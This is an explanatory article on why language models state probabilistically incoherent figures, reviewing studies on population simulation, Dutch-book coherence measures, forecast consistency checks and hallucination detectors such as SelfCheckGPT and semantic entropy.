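The failure, then, is in the conditional probabilities the model has learned. A trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the previous two, shows this clearly. In the preprint's example, a sentence about a man or a woman who is "completely out of" their mind needs "his" or "her" next. Because the trigram model uses only "out of", it must give the same probabilities for the next word in both sentences, and it gets the word wrong at least half the time. Current models can use thousands of earlier words, but a model that hasn't learned how two figures depend on each other has much the same problem, even when both figures are in its context.

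Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, measured such failures in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer to a multiple-choice question. They compared its probabilities with the answers Americans gave to 20 two-option questions between 2017 and 2021. Jev put the share of people who see men and women as similar in workplace abilities at 61%, close to the survey's 63%. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, it put the share at 16%, compared with 56% in the survey. The model had learned that traditional values go with seeing fewer similarities, but it greatly exaggerated the difference.

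Wu and Xiao then had Jev generate whole sets of answers, using each answer to help predict the next. In the resulting population, 16.1% of people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 28.0% in the survey. The survey's separate totals for the two debts would not have revealed this error, because they are consistent with any overlap from 0 to 40.6%.

Reversing the order of the questions also changed the result. Probabilities that describe one joint distribution must give the same population in either order. Jev's two populations differed by 8.8% of their probability in the debt example and by 11.9% in one on race relations, so in each case one order or both must be off by at least half that much, whatever the true answers are. Agreement between the two orders would not have proved either one right. When Jev predicted the later answers on race relations separately, so that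 order couldn't matter, the result was still 23.1% away from the survey. The study shows that these failures happen but not how common they are, because it covers one version of one model and Wu and Xiao did not choose the questions at random.

Order can matter in ordinary language models too. *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the probabilities of a left-to-right model define exactly one joint distribution over texts. But a page that gives home ownership first and a page that gives renting first are different texts, and the model's design doesn't force it to produce the same pairs of figures in both.

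Models that can fill in a text in any order are not even guaranteed to define a single probability distribution over texts. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a true joint distribution gives a text the same probability regardless of the order in which its tokens are predicted. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that in LLaDA-2.1, one such any-order model, changing the order could shift the log-probability of the same text by 0.49 nats per token, which changes the probability by a factor of about 1.6 per token.

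### Gödel's theorem and finite lists of figures

*Loki's Dance of Illusions* calls logical inconsistencies in language models "fundamentally unavoidable", not only a result of imperfect training. Its main argument rests on Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to formal theories, meaning fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. The theorem shows that a consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The survey treats a language model as such a theory and concludes that the model can't check its own output for contradictions.

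The comparison is weak because a language model assigns probabilities to texts and does not derive them from axioms. Even if the comparison held, the conclusion would not follow. A theory that can't prove its own consistency may still be consistent, and the theorem applies only to consistent theories. Ordinary arithmetic, for example, cannot prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians have never found a contradiction in it.

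Gödel's limit also concerns the infinite set of statements a theory could derive, whereas a page about Eastmere contains a finite list of figures. It takes one addition to find that 62% and 45% add up to more than 100%, and a few multiplications to work out the growth implied by a set of marriage and mortality figures. Some checks are harder because the page leaves out quantities that could reconcile its claims, but a program can determine in a finite number of steps whether the equations and bounds in these examples are consistent. A model can do the same by writing out the calculation or calling a calculator, without proving anything general about itself.

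The survey also argues from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever end on a given input. No program can do this for every program and input. By the survey's reasoning, a model can't determine in advance when its text will stop and can't explore infinitely many possible texts. But a working chatbot has a length limit, and if its conditional probabilities are right, it can write one consistent text without exploring the others.

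The survey's remaining argument is that each token depends only on what came before, which it illustrates with the chain-rule product. This doesn't by itself explain contradictions, because a model that never contradicted itself would have a product of the same form. The survey is right that always choosing the most probable next token can miss the most probable text overall. That is a weakness of some methods for choosing tokens, but it can't produce a contradiction to which the model assigns zero probability.

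### How well models have learned real populations

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how accurate the learned probabilities are, using ten US datasets that include the census bureau's American Community Survey, FBI arrest statistics and surveys of health, drug use and household finances. Its 169 tasks cover how an outcome varies across the population. Of these, 75 compare groups that differ in one characteristic, such as age, and 94 compare groups that differ in two to five.

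Plečko and colleagues obtained the models' figures in two ways. They asked questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compared the probability the model gave to "yes" with the actual share of 16-year-olds who had. They also asked the models to state the probability by choosing 0%, 100% or one of the five-point ranges in between.

The score depends on how far the model's distribution is from the real one, averaged over the groups and weighted by their size. A score of 100 means the difference is no larger than sampling error in the data could explain. A score of 0 means the model is no closer than an uninformed baseline, which gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, the baseline gives everyone 0%, 50% or 100%, whichever is closest to the truth.

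For Eastmere, where 62% own their home, an even guess of 50% is off by 12 points. A model that answers 55% is off by 7, so it would score about 100 × (1 − 7/12) = 42, ignoring sampling error. The best average scores were no better than that:

| Method | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the probability | 41 | 33 |

The method may partly explain the lower scores for ordinary questions. Users generally want the most likely answer, and a model that reliably picks it will put nearly all its probability on "no" when 25% of a group would say "yes". It would then score poorly even if it could state the right percentage when asked.

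Asking for the probability avoids this problem, but the models still score low compared with a very simple baseline. On 63 of the tasks with several characteristics, a baseline that gave every group the correct overall average scored 46, even though it had no information about how groups differ. Plečko and colleagues write that if this baseline had set the zero point, all the models would have scored close to 0.

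Language models can be expected to struggle with many characteristics because accurate estimates then require much more data. A classical 1982 result by Charles Stone, cited by Plečko and colleagues, puts the best possible error at about n^(−1/(2 + d)) for n observations and d characteristics. Halving the error then takes 2^(2 + d) times as much data, which is 8 times for one characteristic and 128 times for five. The models did do worse overall on the tasks with several characteristics, but among those tasks their scores didn't clearly fall as the number rose from two to five, perhaps because there were too few tasks of each size. Training the models further on samples from the same datasets helped only a little.

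These results show that models often get the differences between groups wrong, so a page can have subgroup rates that don't average out to its overall rate. But the results measure accuracy, and a low score doesn't by itself show that a model's figures conflict.

### Newer models

Plečko and colleagues mainly tested downloadable models: Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 7B, Phi-4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the 63 tasks, and both did better than the downloadable models. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. More recent evidence, from surveys of attitudes and reported behaviour, is mixed.

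*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with World Values Survey answers on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust, for more than 600 groups that differed in country, age, education and other characteristics. Giving every group the average answer was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 comparisons. The paper also measured how well the similarities between groups in the models' answers matched those in the survey. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Some models produced large differences between groups, but usually between the wrong groups.

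Only four of the 164 comparisons involve GPT-5.6 Terra, the one proprietary model in the study. The rest involve downloadable models, most with 2 to 31 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

The strongest systems seem to do better. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how particular groups had answered. The models scored about 79 to 83% on the direction of 382 group differences too large to be sampling noise. They got half credit for repeating the national figure, which they did for 14 to 20% of the differences.

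On a separate set of recent survey results, correcting the Claude models' figures would have meant moving an average of 3.7 to 3.9% of answers to another option, compared with 5.1% for the national figure alone. The Claude models were therefore more accurate than the national average alone, unlike most of the models that da Silva and colleagues tested. There is little reason to suspect a bias in their favour, because Imam founded the company that sells a rival model, which did worse on this set. However, the prompt supplied the national average, which a model writing a page from memory would have to get right on its own.

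Even a model with accurate averages may give answers that vary too little. *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested how well models imitate people's answers about purchases. Several models reproduced people's preferences among combinations of brand and promotion. But the models' answers about how much people would buy clustered around the typical answer, so none of the models matched the spread of human answers as well as a baseline built from the overall distribution.

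### Reasoning, code and search

Writing out intermediate steps can fix errors of calculation. According to OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Adding up percentages step by step can likewise reveal that they come to 107%. But reasoning can't supply a figure that the model never learned. Plečko and colleagues tested models on 63 tasks. The two best performers were o4-mini, a reasoning model, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, and the researchers judged that neither did well.

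Search should help with missing figures, and the preprint cites several studies in which it reduced hallucinations. But in the one test on population figures, Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0, and it scored 0 on all of them again. These were its worst tasks, however, and they asked about groups defined by several characteristics at once. Published tables seldom break figures down so finely, so the model may have had little to find. Newer search systems may also do better than one from 2025.

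Search can reintroduce the problem of mixed sources. A model that looks up the US marriage rate for 2023 can find both the crude rate of 6.1 and the refined rate of 31.5, and must distinguish them because they are based on different populations. According to the preprint, the usual grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Running code makes the arithmetic reliable, and a few lines are enough to calculate a net reproduction rate. None of these experiments gave a model a code tool and measured whether its figures conflicted less often, so the size of the benefit is unclear. It would depend on what the model put into the program. Code that multiplies children per married woman by the share who marry will return a precise but wrong answer if the number of children covers only women who married young.

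## Percentages that break the rules of probability

If 62% of Eastmere's households own their home, a household drawn at random has a 62% chance of being an owner. Every percentage of a population works as a probability in this way, so the rules of probability limit which percentages can appear together. Four rules cover most cases in ordinary text:

- Complements: a share and the share of everyone else add up to 100%, like Eastmere's owners and renters.
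- Conjunctions: the share with two characteristics can't exceed the share with either one, and can't be less than the two shares added together minus 100%. If 62% of households own their home and 70% have a car, between 32% and 62% do both.
- Conditional probability: the share of a group that has some characteristic is the share of the population in both, divided by the share in the group. If 62% own and 31% own with a mortgage, half of the owners have a mortgage.
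- The law of total probability: the overall share is the average of the groups' shares, weighted by their size, as long as the groups cover everyone and don't overlap.

A set of stated probabilities is probabilistically coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Coherent percentages could all be true of some possible population, though not necessarily the real one.

### Married men, married women and all adults

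Suppose a model writes that 50% of a country's adults are married, including 55% of men and 52% of women, and that there are equal numbers of each. By the law of total probability, the overall share must be:

0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 52% = 53.5%

The model's 50% is 3.5 points too low, and rounding to whole numbers could account for at most 1 point of that. Even if the numbers of men and women were unequal, the total would have to be between 52% and 55%.

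The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the rules of probability in the 1930s with an argument about bets. He treated a probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if an event happens, so someone who thinks the event is 60% likely should be willing to buy or sell the ticket for 60p. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) explains that a Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a profit whatever the facts are.

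The marriage figures allow one. With equal numbers of men and women, they imply that 27.5% of adults are married men and 26% are married women. Before someone draws an adult at random, a trader buys a "married" ticket for 50p and sells a "married man" ticket for 27.5p and a "married woman" ticket for 26p, which leaves 3.5p in hand. If the adult is married, the trader collects £1 on one ticket and pays out £1 on another. If not, no ticket pays, so the trader keeps the 3.5p in both cases.

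De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how incoherent a set is by the largest profit that a trader can guarantee per £1 of tickets, which they call the arbitrage profit. Here it is 3.5p on three tickets, or 1.17p each. The 1.17p is also the distance from coherence, since moving each of the three prices by that amount would make them coherent and no smaller adjustment would.

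The betting argument is hardly needed for percentages of a real population, since counts of people follow the rules of probability anyway. It matters more for forecasts of single events, where there is no population to count.

### The smallest correction

A program can make the marriage figures coherent by changing them as little as possible, which usually means minimising the sum of the squared changes. The gap of 3.5 points is divided by 1.5, the sum of the squared weights in the equation (1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), which gives 2.33. The total rises by that amount, and each group's figure falls by half of it:

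- all adults: 50 + 2.33 = 52.3%
- men: 55 − 1.17 = 53.8%
- women: 52 − 1.17 = 50.8%

The average of 53.8 and 50.8 is 52.3, so the figures are now consistent. The squared changes add up to 8.17, compared with 12.25 for changing only the total and 49 for changing only one group.

This correction always brings the figures closer to the truth overall. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a version of this result that extends work by Predd and colleagues from 2009. The true figures are themselves coherent, and the nearest coherent set is closer than the original figures to every other coherent set. In the marriage example, the total squared error falls by 8.17 whatever the truth is:

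| Figure that was wrong | True values (all, men, women) | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53.5, 55, 52 | 12.25 | 4.08 |
| Men | 50, 48, 52 | 49 | 40.83 |
| Women | 50, 55, 45 | 49 | 40.83 |

But the correction doesn't show which figure was wrong. It spreads the change over all three figures in each row, so it makes two correct figures wrong. Changing either the total or the group figures could also satisfy the law of total probability, and least squares treats all three as equally doubtful. If the 50% came from a census and the model had guessed the rest, it would be better to keep the 50% and lower the others to 51.5% and 48.5%.

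The corrected percentages of men and women who are married differ by 3 points, which may break a rule unrelated to probability. If every marriage joins a man and a woman who are both adults living in the country, there are as many married men as married women. If the country also has equal numbers of men and women, the two percentages must be the same. Spouses abroad or marriages between men could explain the difference.

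### Small groups that don't add up to large ones

The law of total probability also applies when researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. A real survey obeys it automatically, because the result for women combines the answers of every smaller group of women, but a model that answers separately for each group may not.

In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), Li, Li and Qiu tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) on two questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, one on abortion and one on policy towards unauthorised immigrants. The models answered as 395 kinds of people, defined by sex, race, education and religion, such as a Hispanic Catholic man with a graduate degree. They also answered for broader groups, defined by fewer of these characteristics or none. For each model, the researchers combined the answer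 probabilities for the small groups, using the survey's weights, and compared the result with the probabilities the model gave when asked directly about the larger group.

The two did not match on abortion for any of the models. When the description gave at most sex, race and education, the leading answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When it also gave religion, the leading answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. About 50% of the survey's respondents chose the first answer and 23% the second. Since the switch came when religion was added, it may have more to do with religion than with the number of characteristics.

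GPT-4's accuracy for women was about 0.5 when it answered for them directly and about 0.35 when the researchers combined its answers for small groups. Accuracy here is the chance that an answer drawn from the model matches that of a random member of the group. This score favours models that always give the most common answer. On the abortion question, such a model would score 0.50 across all the survey's respondents, while a model that reproduced the exact split of opinion would score only 0.33. The gap between 0.5 and 0.35 therefore shows that GPT-4 described women's opinions in two different ways, but the higher score doesn't make the direct answer more realistic.

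The mismatches were smaller on immigration, probably because the models gave nearly everyone the same answer, and groups that all give the same answer will always add up. In almost all groups, GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas put more than 95% of the probability on one option. Only about 30% of the survey's groups were that uniform, and many of those must have been tiny, since the survey had 6,475 respondents in 395 groups, an average of 16 per group. Even a correct total would not show that the groups are right. Da Silva and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary models that match the overall survey result exactly, although one removes the differences between groups, one exaggerates them and one gives them to the wrong groups.

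These models are old, and Li and colleagues had them answer as a member of each group. Asking for percentages worked better in the tests by Plečko and colleagues, and might have given more consistent results here.

### A statement and its negation

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested coherence more directly by asking for several related probabilities about the same case. Each of the 160 cases had exactly three possible labels. In 100, the question was whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes", a "no" or no clear answer to the paper's research question.

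For each of the three labels, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked once per case which label was right. They could check the answers for consistency without knowing the correct label, because the probabilities that a label does and doesn't apply must add up to 100%, and so must the probabilities of the three labels.

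They compared Jev, the commercial model from Wu and Xiao's survey study, with Qwen3.8-27B, a downloadable model that they ran without its reasoning mode. Qwen normally answers in text, so they got its probabilities in two ways. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer, and they asked the model to write its probabilities down.

| | Jev | Qwen, first word | Qwen, written |
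|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% for a label and its negation | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| Average total for the three labels | 114% | 71% | 103% |
| Pairs with "yes" more likely for both | 31 of 480 | 4 of 480 | 47 of 480 |
| Pairs with "no" more likely for both | 1 of 480 | 196 of 480 | 10 of 480 |

The two methods gave opposite errors for the same model, so part of the incoherence comes from how a researcher obtains the probabilities. Qwen's written probabilities were also very coarse, and 70% of them were either 5% or 95%. They broke the rule less often than Jev's, but by larger margins.

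Jev's probabilities were more coherent than Qwen's first-word probabilities even when the two models were similarly confident. A model that answers close to 0% or 100% has less room to be incoherent, so Li and colleagues also compared pairs where both models gave a label a similar probability. On those pairs, Jev was off by 2.8 points and Qwen by 25.7. Jev's answers varied slightly when a question was repeated, but that noise would put a coherent model off by only 1.3 points, about a fifth of Jev's actual error.

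Most of Jev's error came from the questions about single labels. Exactly one of three labels applies in every case, so their probabilities must average 33.3%, but Jev's averaged 38.0%. This excess is included once in the sum of a label and its negation, and three times in the sum of all three labels. When Jev had to choose among the labels in one question, its probabilities always added up to 100%, but they still differed from its answers to the single-label questions by 9 points on average.

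Someone who wants a breakdown of a population should therefore ask for all the shares in one question. This makes it easier to get a total of 100%, but it doesn't make the shares correct. A model that gave every label a probability of one third and every negation two thirds would pass all of the checks, even though its answers would be the same in every case. Newer or larger models may do better than these two. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's answers followed the complement rule almost perfectly.

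Wording can change the probability a model gives a claim, even if the model has learned its training text perfectly. In a simplified version of a theorem by Dragonevskiy, two authors write equal amounts of the text. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it, and each uses their own style 60% of the time and the other's style 40% of the time. The model will then give the claim a 60% probability when a question is in the first author's style and 40% when it is in the second's. If the model trades at those probabilities, a trader can buy a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true for 40p, sell it back for 60p, and make 20p whether or not the claim is true.

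Style is evidence of who is writing in the training text, so it is reasonable for the model to use it that way, but a user's phrasing is not evidence of whether the claim is true. Dragonevskiy argues that only training that compares the same claim in two contexts could close the gap, and that more data or a larger model would not, because pretraining never makes that comparison. The early-marriage and late-marriage traditions in the previous section could cause the same problem if the style of a question led the model to answer from one of them.

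### Probabilities inside the model

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal computations instead of asking the models for them. They gave statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings to 12 downloadable models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. While a model processes a statement, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to turn these into probabilities that the statement is true, false or neither. "Neither" was for statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. They then adjusted the probabilities to match how often the probe was right on a separate set of statements.

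A second probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P", where x and P are two of the statements. In the logic the researchers adopted, a conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same status as P. The conditional therefore can't be more likely than P to be true, or more likely than P to be false. The probability that it is neither must be at least the probability that x is false, and at most the sum of that probability and the probability that P is neither.

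For any one model and subject, at most 0.206% of the pairs met all of these conditions. For several models, no pair did.

This result is less damning than it sounds, because the test leaves almost no room for error. Together, the conditions require each of the conditional's three probabilities to differ from P's by no more than the probability that x is false. That probability was often small, because the researchers used only statements that the probe had not classified as false. Suppose it is 1%, and the probe rates P as 95% true, 2% false and 3% neither. If the second probe rates the conditional as 94% true, 3% false and 3% neither, the pair fails, because the conditional is 1 point too likely to be false.

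Exact coherence is too strict a standard for probabilities measured in this way, so it is better to measure how far they are from the nearest coherent set. Dies and colleagues found that set by least squares, as in the marriage example. The typical adjustment per probability (median across the models) was 1.5 points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings.

Such averages can hide larger errors. Among the pairs in which the conditional was too likely to be false, the average excess ranged from 3.5 to 18.4 points, depending on the model and subject. Some of this excess may come from the probes, since the researchers trained separate ones for statements and conditionals without requiring them to agree. The test also checks only one pair at a time, so a model could pass on every pair and still have probabilities that are incoherent as a set.

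A check on percentages in a text should allow for rounding, but the marriage figures are off by more than rounding can explain. If probabilities change when the question is repeated, the check should also allow for that variation, as in the comparison with Jev's noise.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can measure their accuracy until the events have happened. *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2024) and *Consistency checks for language model forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether related forecasts fit together, and found violations of rules such as the one that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. According to Andrews and Sarkar, the 2025 paper also used a measure of inconsistency based on arbitrage,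 showed that incoherent forecasts can be improved on average whatever happens, and found that more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar searched for the best possible Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts, whereas Paleka and colleagues checked selected rules. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, usually without its name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They divided all possible returns into four ranges and asked about each range and every combination of two or three, which made 14 questions. Each question went into a separate conversation. A program then calculated the arbitrage profit.

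In one particularly incoherent set, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually moves) and a 38.33% chance that it would rise by less than that. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave the two ranges together a probability of 81.67%. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the stock lands in its range, and is priced at the model's probability. Buying the two separate tickets for 78.33p and selling the combined one for 81.67p guarantees a profit of 3.34p, or about 1.1p per ticket.

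The average profit per £1 of tickets over 100 combinations of stock and date ranged from 0.2p for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.9p for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit also measures how far a set of forecasts is from obeying the rules of probability. To obey them, an average set from the Mistral model would need at least one probability to change by about 20 percentage points.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. But the most coherent models were usually the most accurate, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean they were identical.

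This correlation makes coherence a promising way to compare forecasters before the outcomes are known. However, it is based on only 15 models and one kind of question, and weaker models may simply be both less coherent and less accurate. Several models were also trained on data from after the forecast dates, so they may have known some of the outcomes, which could affect their accuracy scores. A comparison between models also doesn't show that a given model's more coherent forecasts are its more accurate ones.

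Coherence also depended heavily on the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B how often the stock's past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Instructing it to start from those frequencies and then apply judgment made them less coherent, as did adding a relevant news headline. Irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit about tenfold. Questions that linked two stocks or several days exposed further conflicts. A low arbitrage profit on a few simple questions is weak evidence of coherence, because more questions can reveal new conflicts but can't remove old ones.

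Correcting the forecasts to the nearest coherent set would improve the Brier score whatever the outcome, but often by very little. If no probability has to move by more than 0.2 percentage points, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.002², or 0.000004, which is negligible next to a score of about 0.2. Coherent forecasts can also be terrible. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster is coherent despite being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

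Training a model to be coherent can produce a similar result. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated trader and reduced the trader's profit on statements and their negations about a hundredfold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration (a mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model became almost perfectly coherent partly by being almost certain of most of its answers. If a model gives a claim 99% and its negation 1%, the trader can't profit, even if the claim is false.

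## Comparing repeated answers, and why agreement is not proof

A user can test a model by asking several related questions, as in the stock forecasts, and checking whether the answers break a rule. The user can also ask one question several times, which requires no rule, only a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Several hallucination detectors compare a model's answers to the same question, asked repeatedly. They work fairly well on guesses that change from one answer to the next, but badly on errors that the model repeats.

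### Checking a passage against twenty others

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced an early detector of this kind. A model first writes a passage at temperature 0, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens. It then writes 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1, where it samples tokens according to their probabilities. A program compares each sentence of the first passage with all 20 samples.

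Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making that comparison. The most accurate was to ask a language model whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The sentence's score is the average, so a higher score means less support. If a sentence gives the mean age at marriage as 25, and five samples give 25, 25, 25, 27 and 22, the score is 2/5 = 0.4. If the sentence had given 27, the score would be 0.8. A true detail can also get a high score, because a sample that leaves it out doesn't support it.

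They tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. On a scale where random flagging would score 73 and perfect flagging 100, the method scored 93, compared with 81 to 88 for measures based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. A version that needed less computation scored 92.5. It used natural language inference, which decides whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

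In a harder test, the method had to find the entirely false sentences in passages that were not invented throughout. It scored 53, compared with 30 for random flagging. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score to 65, though the article had made almost no difference on the easier test. So a reference helped most where true and false sentences appeared together, as they do on a page with one or two wrong figures.

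### Semantic entropy and five ages at marriage

SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, score the question instead, by measuring how much the answers to it vary in meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other.
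3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

The formula is:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. A researcher who can see the token probabilities can calculate P(c) from them. Otherwise, the researcher can estimate P(c) as the share of sampled answers in group c, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

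Suppose the five answers about age at marriage are "25", "twenty-five", "25 years old", "27" and "22". The first three mean the same thing, so the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with all different meanings would give ln 5 = 1.61. A program that compared only the wording would also give 1.61 here, since no two answers use the same words.

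Semantic entropy doesn't measure how far apart the figures are. If the last two answers were 60 and 12, the entropy would still be 0.95, so for numbers it makes sense to look at the spread as well. Differences in precision can also cause false alarms. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and to "1 October 1998" in others. The answers were compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the question.

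Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, while entropy based on exact wording scored 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models tested were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Like GPT-3, they are now very old, so the scores of both methods are mainly of historical interest, though researchers still use the methods as baselines.

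An early complaint about comparing repeated answers was that it takes extra computing. In Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?*, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch described a trade-off between that computing and the hallucinations it avoids. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2024 approach that uses less computing, in which probes provide a similar signal without repeated sampling.

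Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. They warn that the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because of its training data.

### Writing the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, resampled single sentences within a longer text. In one of their examples, ChatGPT was describing William T. Freeman, a computer-vision researcher, and wrote that he was born on August 15, 1955. The procedure then went as follows:

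1. An extraction program reduced the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and removed the object, which left "He; was born; _".
2. ChatGPT received the text before that sentence and wrote a new sentence to fill the gap: "He was born in 1960."
3. In a separate request, ChatGPT explained whether the two sentences contradicted each other, then answered yes or no.
4. After a "yes", it rewrote the original sentence without the conflicting information, which left only that Freeman was born in the United States.

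Wikipedia gives his birth year as 1957, so both dates were wrong. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were false, so choosing the better one would not have helped. Deleting the detail is safer, though it leaves the reader with less information.

Across descriptions of 30 subjects, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences had a contradictory second version. The figure was 15.7% for GPT-4 and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, the weakest of the four models. Human annotators could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so a check that needs no reference was particularly useful for those. These results are for models from 2023, and current models may have very different rates.

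The 17.7% figure measures how unstable the model's answers are. A reader of the original page would see only one sentence from each pair, so a page with many unstable sentences may contain no contradiction. The method also compares only sentences written for the same position, so it would not compare a 62% ownership rate in one paragraph with a 45% renting rate in another. Mündler and colleagues leave such conflicts to future work.

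Both versions of a sentence also follow the same earlier text, so if an earlier figure is wrong, a good model may make both versions agree with it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found evidence of this effect in small Qwen3 models, with at most 8 billion parameters. When several false claims came in a row, semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the later ones than on the first.

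### Changing what surrounds the question

A model may give the same answer every time a question is repeated word for word, but a different one when something irrelevant changes. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, test for this by starting the prompt with a sentence that is on the same topic as the question but gives no clue to the answer. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

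The test compares 30 answers to the plain question with 30 answers to versions with different added sentences, measuring the distance between the two sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The consistency score is 1 minus that distance. If a model outputs 25 every time on the plain question but splits evenly between 25 and 22 when a sentence is added, repeating the plain question would make the model look certain, but this test would not.

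The AUROCs below are averages over 16 models and show how well three kinds of consistency predicted correct answers:

| Task | Same question repeated | Question reworded | Context added |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Biographies | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |

Adding context beat plain repetition every time, but by at most 0.06. Rewording did worse than plain repetition, perhaps because rewording can slightly change a question's meaning, as Wu and colleagues suggest. On statistics questions, none of the three methods did much better than chance. The models gave stable wrong answers to a noticeable group of those questions, and Wu and colleagues suspect shared misconceptions. The models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current.

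Rewording is more useful for sorting errors than for finding them. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reworded questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had got wrong. With about ten rewordings, plus changes to the instructions and sampling settings, 62% of the errors became right answers at least once, and 36% never did. In the remaining 2%, a model expressed uncertainty.

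Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for confident errors that no rewording corrects. The 2024 paper uses it for almost the opposite, errors that change with the random seed. Anyone comparing results on confabulations needs to check which kind the researchers counted.

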